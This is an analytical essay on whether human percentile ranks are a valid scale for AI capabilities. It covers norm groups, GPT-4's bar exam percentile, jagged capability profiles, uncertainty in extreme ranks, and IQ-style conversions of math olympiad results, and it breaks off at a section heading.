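# Whether human percentile ranks are a valid scale for uneven AI capabilities

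## What a human percentile claim says about an AI system

People often describe an AI system's ability by ranking it among humans, saying for example that a model reached the 90th percentile on a professional exam or that it is "as able as the top 100,000th human". Such ranks are easy to picture and seem to put very different systems on one scale. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities with tests, have dealt with such claims about people for about a century, and most of the concepts for judging these claims about AI systems come from their work.

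"As able as the top 100,000th human" could mean that only one person in 100,000 is as able as the system, or that the system matches the 100,000th most able person alive. In a conversation about programmers or surgeons, it could instead mean the 100,000th best member of that profession, which is just the top 10% if the profession has a million members.

### The terms and the arithmetic

Putting numbers on these readings takes a few definitions. The *percentile rank* of a score is the percentage of scores in a specified set that lie below it. That is the wording, more or less, of NCME's *Assessment Glossary*, a list of testing terms from the American National Council on Measurement in Education. Suppose 20 pupils take a spelling test and 15 of them score lower than Ana. Her percentile rank is 75. (Some textbooks also count half of the tied scores. If three classmates had exactly Ana's score,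 that rule would lift her to 85, so even the simplest definition leaves some room.)

The 20 pupils are Ana's *norm group*, the people whose scores define the percentiles. If the same paper were ranked against those of professional proofreaders, she would drop to near the bottom, even though her spelling ability hadn't changed. NCME distinguishes norms that represent a well-defined population from "user norms", which summarise whoever took the test, including volunteers. A percentile on the bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers, is a rank among the people who sat it.

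A *z-score* is the distance between a score and the norm group's average, counted in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread:

z = (score − average) / standard deviation

On a test with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, a score of 75 is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which is a z-score of 1.5. If the scores follow a normal distribution, each z-score corresponds to one percentile rank: 0 to the 50th percentile, 1 to the 84th, 2.3 to the 99th, and 3.1 to the 99.9th. Far above the average, even a large increase in z-score barely changes the percentile rank. Going from 3.1 to 4.26 adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet about one person in 1,000 reaches 3.1 and only one in 100,000 reaches 4.26.

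An IQ score expresses a percentile rank in different units. Test makers set the norm group's average to 100 and its standard deviation to 15, so IQ = 100 + 15z, and a score of 130 is higher than about 98% of people's scores. Giving the "IQ-equivalent" of a rank only converts units and does not imply that anyone has taken an IQ test.

With a normal distribution, the three readings come out like this:

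| Reading of "top 100,000th human" | Share of the norm group at or above | Percentile rank | z-score | IQ-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.999 | 4.26 | 164 |
| The 100,000th of 8.3 billion people | 1 in 83,000 | 99.9988 | 4.22 | 163 |
| The 100,000th in a profession of a million | 1 in 10 | 90 | 1.28 | none |

Reading the claim as one person in 100,000 or as the 100,000th person in the world gives nearly the same result, but only because the world's population happens to be close to 100,000 times 100,000, or ten billion. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which follows the UN's projections, puts the population at 8.30 billion for July 2026. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion, a difference too small to change the z-score's second decimal. In the United States, which has 342.6 million people by the bureau's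 estimate, the 100,000th person is only about 1 in 3,400, with a z-score of 3.44 and an IQ-equivalent of 152.

The profession's z-score of 1.28 may reflect as much skill as a much higher z-score in the general population. Suppose that there are a million surgeons and that they include everyone who is any good at surgery. The 100,000th best surgeon is then also the 100,000th best person alive at surgery, with a z-score of 1.28 among surgeons and 4.22 among all people. The table gives no IQ for this reading because 1.28 would convert to an IQ of 119 only if surgeons were a random sample of the public.

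Researchers do use ranks as extreme as one in 100,000. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) define levels of a capability by the share of the world's population that would succeed at a task. Their scale is logarithmic, so with a base of ten, level 5 means that one person in 100,000 would succeed. They propose it because they think most "human-level" claims depend too much on the choice of benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and on which people the AI was compared with.

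All the figures in the table are *norm-referenced*, meaning they compare a score with those of other test-takers. A *criterion-referenced* score measures performance against a fixed description of what a test-taker can do. "Swims faster than 80% of her club" is norm-referenced, "can swim a kilometre without stopping" is criterion-referenced, and neither follows from the other. Similarly, someone who learns that a model is level with the top 100,000th human still has to find out what that human can do. But criteria come in different units, as Romero and colleagues point out. Nobody can say whether remembering nine two-digit numbers is more or less than reaching a certain level of metacognition, the knowledge of one's own thinking. A percentile has the same form in every subject, which is probably most of its appeal.

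### Uneven profiles

Researchers find that AI systems have an *uneven* or "jagged" profile, meaning that their strengths and weaknesses differ sharply from the usual human pattern. This makes human ranks harder to apply to them.

The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks within the abilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks on average and worked 25.1% faster. On another task, which the researchers picked because it was outside those abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than those without it. The consultants had difficulty because tasks on either side of this "frontier" looked about equally hard. In the journal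 version, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) say explicitly that the frontier is jagged compared with expectations based on human capabilities.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described uneven AI capabilities in 1988, when he remarked that computers could more easily match adults on intelligence tests than one-year-olds at perception and movement. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) described two computers that played chess "within the top 100 players in the world", at a time when robotics could produce only an unreliable machine for picking up the pieces.

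People are uneven too, so *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures a model against the typical human pattern and counts it as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses resemble the human ones. The method also yields a one-number index of jaggedness. The paper's example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. On the AIME, a mathematics contest, the human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and the model scored 13.20, a z-score of 1.99. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the human average was 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41%, a z-score of −1.02. The model is therefore in about the top 3% at mathematics and the bottom 16% at visual reasoning. These z-scores use different norm groups, because the paper treats the mathematics contestants as experts, and the gap would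 be wider if both scores were compared with the general public's.

Profiles also change quickly. Gemini 3 Pro, the next model in the series, had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47 on the same two tests, so the dip below the human average was gone.

Recent models' abilities are still uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave elementary questions to people and to 18 recent models. People were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76%) and most accurate on visual ones (84%). For the models the order was reversed, from 98% on mathematical questions down to 83% on visual ones. Across 19 finer categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so the categories people found harder tended to be easier for models. But the question set was unusual. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had answered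 incorrectly, and they scored people and models on different subsets, so they compare only the order of the categories.

Current models' strengths and weaknesses also vary within what people would call a single ability, so it is too simple to say that these models reason well and see badly. *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgment, includes questions about which objects lie near another one. People answered 71.3% of these correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 85.6% correctly, though here too people and models answered different subsets.

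### A test, an ability, ability overall

"As able as" is also ambiguous about what the rank measures. Suppose a model outscores 99,999 of every 100,000 people on a mathematics contest.

In its narrowest sense, a human percentile claim means that a model has a certain rank among people on a certain test. If the comparison with people was fair, the claim is true however the model performs elsewhere. But it is of limited interest, since few people care about contest problems for their own sake.

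Most people who hear an AI system's human percentile on a math test will take it as a claim about mathematical ability. Psychologists call such an ability a *construct*, which can't be observed directly and has to be inferred from how someone does on a sample of questions. This is a familiar inference to make about people, since a student who solves hard contest problems can nearly always do percentages too. It may not work for a model, and AI researchers have often not checked. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) criticizes most large benchmarks for targeting performance in some domain of tasks without careful attention to the constructs behind it.

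A rank "in vision" also depends on how many abilities the word covers and how much each one counts. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides visual perception into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra ranks first outright among the models in 11 of them but trails Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception, and models with similar totals can have quite different strengths.

The broadest claim drops the qualifier and ranks the system in overall ability. The most careful attempt to approach such a ranking is a Google DeepMind proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Under this proposal, the system and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would complete the same tasks, with many tasks for each of ten cognitive faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. Researchers would then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms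 in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues do not combine the ten percentile ranks into an overall rank. They say that a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties could match almost anyone in the sample across the whole range, but they would want further scrutiny before concluding much from that result.

Ranks in ten faculties do not determine an overall rank. A person at the 99th percentile in all ten would be much rarer than one in 100. If the faculties were unrelated, such a person would be one in 10^20, and far fewer than 10^20 people have ever lived. Human abilities correlate, a pattern summarised by the general factor of intelligence, g, so the true figure is far less extreme, but calculating it requires knowing how strong the correlations are. Ranking people by their average score across the ten would give yet another answer.

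*Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a forum post, argues that no one-dimensional scale can fit both people and AI. Its example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269 but could also write Python and speak dozens of languages. One commenter replied that a newer model had passed the 269-word test. Another expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, in which case a single line would show the trend well enough.

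A system that is better than everyone at everything, or worse than everyone at everything, has the same overall rank however one combines the abilities. If a system beats experts at some things and loses to ordinary people at others, its overall rank depends on the rule someone chooses for combining them.

### The premises in between

NCME's glossary treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation of a score, so each new interpretation needs evidence of its own. A speaker who starts from a rank on one test and ends with a rank in ability overall relies on all of the following:

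1. There is a stated norm group, and the people who supplied the scores represent it.
2. The data can locate a rank that far from the average. One in 100,000 takes either an enormous sample or an assumption about the shape of the distribution. The z-scores in the table above assume a normal distribution all the way out.
3. The test measures the same ability in the machine as in people. This is a question of *construct validity*, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct.
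4. Abilities hang together in AI models in something like the way they do in people, so that high scores on some tests are evidence of ability on others.
5. A person and a machine of equal ability have the same distribution of scores. Psychometricians call this *measurement invariance*. Without it, equal scores can stand for unequal abilities.
6. One number can describe the resulting profile without hiding differences that matter for the purpose at hand.

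*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that standardising a test on people makes the procedure reproducible but does not by itself establish construct validity or measurement invariance for artificial systems, so a well-made human test is not enough to establish premises 3 and 5.

The kinds of rank also require different premises. A rank on the mathematics contest requires only premises 1 and 2. A rank in mathematical ability also requires 3 and 5, and only an overall rank requires the entire list. Someone who doubts that abilities are correlated in a language model can therefore still accept that it outscored 99,999 people in 100,000 on the contest, and even that it is that good at mathematics. But this person has no reason to accept the unqualified claim that it is "as able as the top 100,000th human".

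## Which people the AI system is ranked against

A percentile rank means little unless the norm group, the people being compared against, is stated, and people who quote ranks often leave it out. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers, but it did not say which test takers it meant. News outlets and legal scholars repeated the figure.

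### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace the figure. The organisation that writes the Uniform Bar Exam publishes no percentiles for it, and the states that use the exam mostly publish only pass rates, because a licence depends only on passing. OpenAI listed sources for its percentiles on other exams, but none of those sources covers this one. The best clue was a footnote in an early draft of the study that had put GPT-4 through the exam, where the researchers mentioned a percentile chart from a recent sitting. Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, very similar exam. On the chart for February 2019, a score of 300 out of 400 is at the 90th percentile, and GPT-4's reported score was 298. (The published version of the study, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), gives 297.)

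If GPT-4's 90th percentile on the bar exam came from a comparison with February takers, it is a rank among an unusually weak group. Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 takers were repeating the exam. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 282 in July and about 264 in February. GPT-4's score is at the 68th percentile among July takers.

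Nearly a quarter of July takers are also repeating the exam, so Martínez estimated GPT-4's rank among people taking it for the first time, and among those first-timers who passed. Nobody publishes these distributions, so he assumed that scores are normally distributed, took the average for first-timers (287.6) from official data and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points, which puts GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile of first-timers, 0.3 standard deviations above their average.

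| Norm group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July takers | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time takers who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

GPT-4's answers and marks are the same in every row. The last step, from 62 to 45, takes only a little arithmetic. Out of 100 first-time takers, 31 score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62 score below GPT-4. Once the 31 who failed are gone, 69 people remain, and GPT-4 beats 31 of them, which is 45%. (Martínez's abstract gives 48, which in his conversion table is the rank of a score of 300.)

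GPT-4's rank on the essays falls much further, from 42 to 15. It scored 140 out of 200, and Martínez set the pass mark for that half of the exam at 135. Most of the people who scored lower than GPT-4 on the essays were below 135, so they were excluded from the comparison. The 15 is a rough figure because he had to treat anyone below 135 on either half as having failed the whole exam, which he admits is implausible.

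Martínez thinks the right group depends on the purpose. According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, he said that first-time takers are the most accurate comparison, unless the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers, in which case the group should be people who passed. Both choices are defensible, but "top 10% of test takers" sounds like a claim about everyone who takes the bar exam, and GPT-4 wasn't in the top 10% of that group.

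Researchers can avoid this problem when the test has official norms. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 78% of the 2021 questions on an exam that American plastic surgeons take during their training. The exam's norm table puts that score at the 97th percentile of all 1,255 residents. The table also has separate norms for each year of training, so a reader can see whether the model outscores only beginners or also residents who have nearly finished.

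The bar exam claim would still have been flawed if GPT-4 had been ranked against the whole public. Most people have never studied law and would do very badly, so almost any law graduate would rank near the top, and so would a model that had only read a lot of law. Test makers also write and calibrate their questions for a particular population. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, give the example of the SAT, an American college admissions test, which nobody would use to assess young children.

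### Ranks among "skilled adults"

A professional exam at least has an obvious pool of people to choose from. A framework for AI systems in general needs a norm group for every task. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, proposed one such framework at Google DeepMind. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Their levels are mostly percentile ranks:

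| Level | Required performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | better than all humans |

A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most of a wide range of cognitive tasks. "Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill that the task requires, so for writing in English the norm group is people who are literate and fluent in English. This rule is sensible because comparing a translation program with people who don't speak the language would reveal little about how well it translates.

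But the rule doesn't specify how much skill a person needs to count as skilled. For English, literacy is apparently enough. The same essay would rank much lower if the norm group were professional writers. The paper also seems to misapply the rule when it rates DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. Most people are not skilled illustrators, and being better than most people falls short of the 90th percentile required for Expert, even among the unskilled.

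A second difficulty is that "Competent at most tasks" wouldn't correspond to any particular rank among all adults, such as "the top 100,000th human", even if someone fixed the threshold for every task. Suppose that half of all adults have one skill and one in 10,000 has another. A system at the 50th percentile of skilled adults counts as Competent at both. Assuming that nobody outside the skilled group would do better than those in it, the system is level with the top quarter of all adults at the first skill and with the top one in 20,000 at the second.

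Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong in the set, what proportion a system must master (they expect "a very high percentage", though probably not all) and whether some tasks are mandatory.

The later Google DeepMind proposal by Burnell and colleagues uses one norm group for everything, a sample of adults who finished upper secondary school. They chose it because real-world tasks draw on knowledge that people typically develop fully only in adulthood, and often through schooling. A 90 in memory and a 90 in reasoning are therefore at least ranks among the same people. But such a sample contains few lawyers and perhaps no plastic surgeons, so it can't separate a good specialist from an outstanding one.

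### What human baselines look like in practice

A *human baseline* is the set of human scores that researchers compare an AI system's scores with. Romero and colleagues report that a 2025 review of such baselines by Wei and colleagues found pervasive problems: small or convenience samples, different sets of questions for people and models, and no reporting of uncertainty. Romero and colleagues add that AI researchers often test whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers.

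The unreported uncertainty can be large when the sample is small. If a model outscores 18 of 20 people, its percentile rank in that sample is 90. But if the 20 are a random sample of a larger population, the model's rank in that population could plausibly be from about the 68th to the 99th percentile. If the 20 are the researchers' own graduate students, it is hard to name a population they were randomly drawn from.

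Many reports give little or no information about the people an AI system is ranked against. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduce benchmarks of questions about images. They found that 52 had no human baseline, 28 gave a human score without the number of people behind it, and the other 21 gave both. Only one paper mentioned a time limit for its human participants. Kang and colleagues call this a gap in documentation, since the original studies may have been good.

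*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, developers with a human baseline should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. Developers with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference.

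### The conditions of the comparison

The last two items on that list matter because a norm group consists of scores, and the same people score differently under different conditions. Kang and colleagues measured this effect using 960 images, each paired with a two-choice question. Every participant worked under several viewing conditions. In the most hurried one, the image appeared for only 80 milliseconds and the question came afterwards. In the most relaxed one, people read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked. Average accuracy was 66.9% in the hurried condition and 81.0% in the relaxed one. Of the 20 models that answered the same questions, 13 scored higher than people did in the hurried condition, but only 6 scored higher than the same people did in the relaxed one.

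V\*, one of the benchmarks in the study, depends on spotting small details in large pictures. The published human accuracy is 98.95%, but the people Kang and colleagues tested scored 60.6% at best, where guessing would score 50%. They couldn't zoom in, and some of the details may have been too small to make out on the screen. The comparison is approximate because the published score covers the full benchmark with its original answer options. Still, a model that scored 80% would look far worse than people if compared with the published score, and far better if compared with the people in the study.

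Time limits cause similar trouble on written exams. The Uniform Bar Exam gives people 12 hours in total, and GPT-4 reportedly finished it in six minutes (Alexander, 2024, *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*). The limit can lower a slow candidate's score but doesn't affect the model's. It should stay if the job has to be done quickly, because the model's speed is then a real advantage. But if the test is supposed to measure knowledge of law, the limit lowers the norm group's scores for an irrelevant reason. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed as well as accuracy, but they don't count speed as one of their ten faculties.

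Deciding what counts as a tool is harder. People take the bar exam without books, and Martínez argues that GPT-4 effectively takes it with them, because the model retains so much of its training text. One could reply that a lawyer who has memorised a textbook may use that memory in the exam. Internet search is more clearly a tool. Burnell and colleagues point out that a history test no longer measures memory if the system can look up the answers, and they want the people in any baseline to have the same tools as the system.

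The number of attempts and the amount of help also matter. When Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice questions with only a request to answer, it got 70.9% right. When he added worked examples and used the best settings from earlier runs, it got 79.5% right. Among July takers, those scores fall at the 70th and 95th percentiles. The second figure isn't obviously unfair, since people also practise on sample questions before an exam, but a candidate can't sit the exam many times under different instructions and keep the ones that work best.

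GPT-4's essays were also marked differently from the human ones. Trained graders mark the human essays with a detailed rubric, after practising on a common set until their scores agree. Several of the researchers who gave GPT-4 the exam marked its essays themselves by comparing them with published examples of good answers. These researchers were lawyers, and independent lawyers who graded blinded samples gave scores at least as high, but none of the graders reported using the official rubric. According to Martínez, if the true essay score was 9 points lower, GPT-4's essay rank falls from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time test-takers, and from the 15th to below the 5th among those who passed. GPT-4 would still have passed the exam as a whole, because its total score of 298 was 28 points above the usual pass mark.

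Baselines also depend on how hard people try. Paid participants in an online study may have little reason to concentrate on the two-hundredth question, so Kang and colleagues included attention checks and, in one part of their study, excluded a participant for clicking through the questions. Bar candidates have a strong reason to pass but, as Martínez notes, little reason to score far above the pass mark. A high percentile on the bar exam may therefore be less impressive than one on a test where every extra point helps people get into a better school.

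Finally, the people in the norm group may use AI themselves. If they do so secretly in an unsupervised online study, the human baseline partly measures some other model. In other cases, AI assistance belongs in the baseline. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, Morris and colleagues would compare it with a person driving a car that has modern driver assistance, since that is what it would replace. They leave open whether, in general, baselines should include AI assistance, and suggest that the answer may differ from task to task.

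### When a narrow norm group is the right one

The self-driving car example also suggests the best defence of narrow norm groups. A law firm considering giving some of its work to a model wants to know how the model compares with the lawyers who do that work now, not with the average person. Romero and colleagues, who want scales that cover the whole world's population, also say that comparing AI with people is critical for determining when it can automate their tasks. For that purpose, 50 lawyers from the firm would be a better norm group than a representative sample of humanity.

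I think this defence is correct, but only for some claims. The norm group has to be the people whose work the system would take over, not students or crowd workers standing in for professionals. The people in it have to work as they normally do, with their usual reference books, software and AI tools. The test also has to resemble the job, and whether the bar exam resembles legal work is a separate question. The resulting rank is among those workers, so shortening "better than 45% of newly qualified lawyers" to "better than 45% of people" changes the norm group without any new data.

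OpenAI's figure doesn't meet these conditions. If it came from the February chart, it mostly compared GPT-4 with people who had not yet managed to become lawyers. GPT-4's rank among those who passed, the 45th percentile, is closer to what a law firm would want to know. Its 15th percentile rank on the essays may be closer still, since Martínez considers essay writing the part of the exam most like a lawyer's daily work.

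This defence doesn't apply to "as able as the top 100,000th human", because the phrase doesn't specify a job or group of workers. Taken literally, its norm group is everyone alive, and nobody has given a test to a representative sample of the world's population.

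## Why ranks become uncertain far above the average

Even a representative sample of humanity would have to be very large to be likely to include anyone as rare as one in 100,000. The makers of a major IQ test typically collect norms from about 2,200 people, chosen to resemble a country's population. On average, a sample of that size contains 2,200 / 100,000 = 0.022 people of that rank, or about one person per 45 samples.

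If a model outscores everyone in such a sample, the test maker can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 730 people would do as well, but the data can't support a rarer rank than that. To measure a rank of 1 in 100,000 to within about 20% by counting people, a researcher would have to test ten million of them.

### Extending the curve

Nobody tests ten million people, so ranks this extreme come from a curve. A researcher with 2,200 scores can calculate their average and standard deviation, assume that the scores follow a normal distribution, and read off how many people ought to be 4.26 standard deviations above the average. Small errors in these assumptions hardly matter for an IQ of 130, but they matter a great deal for an IQ of 164:

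| Assumption | IQ 130 | IQ 164 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal curve, standard deviation as estimated | 1 in 44 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Standard deviation really 10% larger | 1 in 29 | 1 in 19,000 |
| Standard deviation really 10% smaller | 1 in 76 | 1 in 930,000 |
| Logistic curve instead of a normal one | 1 in 39 | 1 in 2,300 |

If the standard deviation is 10% larger than estimated, a score that looks 4.26 standard deviations above the average is only 4.26 / 1.1 = 3.87 above it, and about one person in 19,000 scores that high. An error of this size is possible even with careful sampling. IQ tests compare people with others of about their own age, and one age group may contain only 200 people. In a random sample of 200, chance alone typically makes the estimated standard deviation wrong by around 5%, and occasionally by 10%.

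The logistic curve is also bell-shaped and here has the same average and standard deviation as the normal curve, but its tails are thicker. A sample of 2,200 people would probably reveal tails this thick, because about nine people would score above 145, compared with three under a normal curve. The sample couldn't reveal a tail that becomes thicker only above about 150, because it would include only about one person in that range.

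Chess has enough recorded games to check the tails of the performance distribution. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, mentions that chess ratings were once based on a normal distribution of performance. Under that assumption, weaker players should have beaten stronger ones much less often than they did, so ratings now use a logistic curve.

### Luck on the day

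All of this takes the score itself as exact, but the same person would get a somewhat different score on another day or with other questions. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people, and 0.9 is a good value for a test. The typical error in one person's score is then

standard deviation × √(1 − 0.9) = 0.32 standard deviations

A 95% band extends about twice that far on either side. For a z-score of 4.26, it runs from 3.65 to 4.88, or from an IQ of 155 to 173. That 18-point range corresponds to ranks from roughly 1 in 7,500 to 1 in 2 million.

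For a person, the middle of this band is also too high. Most people with an extreme score were lucky as well as able, so psychometricians would move the estimate a tenth of the way back towards the average, to a z-score of 3.84. It's unclear whether they should do this for an AI model, which isn't drawn from the human population and has no particular reason to be near its average. The reliability of 0.9 also describes people, so researchers would have to measure a model's consistency separately. This is fairly easy, since they can run the same test hundreds of times and no memory carries over between runs, but repeated runs don't remove the luck in which questions the test contains.

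### Ceilings

Every test has a highest possible score, its *ceiling*. If one person in 2,000 answers every question correctly, a perfect score places someone in the top 1 in 2,000, but the test can't rank people within that group. The standard tables of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, probably the best-known IQ test for adults, stop at 160, a score reached by about 1 person in 32,000.

Ranks are uncertain even just below a test's ceiling, where they depend on one or two hard questions. A test maker can raise the ceiling by adding harder questions, but then has to estimate what fraction of people can answer them, and a sample of 2,200 may not include anyone who can.

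Lewis notes that a ceiling can also mislead people about progress. A model's scores have to level off as they approach 100%, whether or not the model is still improving.

### Order and distance

A rank gives an order without distances, like the finishing positions in a race. The winner may have been a minute ahead or a tenth of a second. Measurement theorists call such a scale *ordinal*. On an *interval* scale, such as degrees Celsius, one more unit is always the same amount more. (Even so, 2°C isn't twice as hot as 1°C. That kind of statement requires a true zero, which the Kelvin scale has.)

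Test makers choose the intervals that make IQ look like an interval scale. In the classical method, they add up each person's correct answers, put the totals in order, and give each rank the z-score it would have on a normal curve. Suppose one person is exactly average, another is at the bottom edge of the top 16%, and a third is at the bottom edge of the top 2.3%. Their z-scores are 0, 1 and 2, so the gaps are equal. If the test makers had chosen a lopsided curve, like those that often describe incomes, the same three people might get 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and the second gap would be almost three times the first. Both curves keep the people in the same order, and their answers provide no evidence for one curve over the other.

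By the usual convention, the distance from a rank of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 is about 18 IQ points, the same as the distance from the average person to the edge of the top 12%. IQ scores can't show whether the difference in ability is the same size in both cases.

Lewis applies this point to AI in general. To tell how fast AI is improving and whether progress is speeding up, people need an interval scale on the vertical axis of their charts, and Lewis argues that they don't have one. A test score has to correspond to what the test measures, which in turn has to correspond to what people care about. Both correspondences only need to hold roughly to support a claim about order. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths. But it would be absurd to call the first pupil 50% better, because claims about distance require both correspondences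 to be nearly exact.

Sometimes a measure shows fairly precisely how much better one person is than another. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Football is more typical. Zinedine Zidane was far better than an ordinary professional, but he didn't run ten times faster or kick ten times harder. Top players' earnings and championships, however, can differ from other players' by a factor of ten or more. These measures put players in roughly the same order but give completely different sizes for the gaps between them.

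Chess ratings are the best candidate for an exception. Each rating corresponds to a strength that has a true zero, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. Being good at chess is almost the same as winning at it, so the scale measures nearly what people care about. Researchers can also treat a benchmark as a series of contests, but then the scale measures success at benchmark questions. A model that beat another on coding problems 99.9% of the time would have odds of about 1,000 to 1, but it wouldn't necessarily be 1,000 times better at coding. Lewis has similar objections to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and to METR's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people.

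An optimist could reply that temperature once had the same problem. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so early thermometers disagreed, and physicists reached a real scale by improving their theories and instruments together. Lewis grants that this might happen for AI but thinks it will be harder, because measures of AI differ much more than thermometers did and have few fixed points like freezing and boiling. He also concedes that people can often tell which of two gaps is larger without a scale, as when they judge that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States.

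This argument affects human ranks obtained by counting less than it affects most charts of AI progress, because "better than 99% of the people tested" describes only the order of the scores. An IQ-test rank of 1 in 100,000, however, is calculated from a distance of 4.26 standard deviations above the average, so it depends on the convention that sets the distances.

### A "Math-IQ" of 177

The blog post *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* (2026) tries to get extreme ranks by counting. It uses the contests that lead to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where school pupils from around the world write proofs for six problems worth 42 points in total. The post takes the number of Americans who reach each stage in a typical year, compares it with the roughly 4.1 million Americans born in one year, and converts the rarity to an IQ:

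| Stage | Americans per year | Rarity | "Math-IQ" | First AI system to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying for the AIME contest | about 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 | OpenAI's o1 (2024) |
| IMO team | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 | AlphaProof (2024) |
| IMO gold medal | about 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 | Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
| IMO perfect score | about 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 | Celia and dots-note-3.0 (2026) |

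The scores behind the last row are reliable. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42, compared with 35 for the best AIs a year earlier. Huawei's Celia also got full marks. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), the companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, had to submit solutions by a deadline, and had them graded by the organisers.

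The arithmetic is also right, and using the normal curve causes no problem here because it only converts a count into other units. If twice as many Americans got perfect scores, the figure of 177 would fall by only two points.

The post treats all 4.1 million young Americans as if they had tried for a perfect score, but almost none of them entered. A perfect score is much less rare among people who sat the 2026 paper. InternetUA reports 7 among 666 contestants, or about 1 in 95. Because those contestants are an extremely strong group, 1 in 95 greatly understates how high a perfect score would rank among everyone, but it is the only rank here that comes from people taking the same test.

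The rarity of a place on the team depends on the contest's rules, which let each country send six pupils, however many are good enough. A country with a hundredth of America's births would also send six. Its team members would be 1 in 6,800, and the same method would give them a Math-IQ of 154. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, a tenured professor of mathematics recalls taking the nine-hour exam that selected the American team and not qualifying.

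Training makes a bigger difference. Contestants usually prepare for years, and most pupils who could have done well never start, though nobody knows how many there are. If only one in 100 of the pupils who could reach a perfect score with training got that training, the ability would be 100 times as common as the achievement. Its frequency would be 1 in 80,000, which corresponds to a Math-IQ of 163.

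Contestants must also be under 20, which excludes almost every professional mathematician. Some of these mathematicians would surely get full marks, perhaps after practice, but no count includes them.

These are all cases of mistaking the rarity of an achievement for the rarity of an ability. Twelve people have walked on the Moon, out of a world population of nearly four billion at the time, so the post's method would give them an IQ of about 187 for walking on the Moon. They were very capable, but few people did it mainly because the missions had few seats.

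The post reasonably notes that a system with full marks might be capable of more, and so presents 177 as a minimum. InternetUA reports that an investor, Deedy Das, gave the 2026 problems to four other leading models and all four scored 42, so the contest can no longer separate them. But accounting for untrained talent would lower the figure, so the true rank of the ability could be well below 177 or well above it.

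### Above the best human

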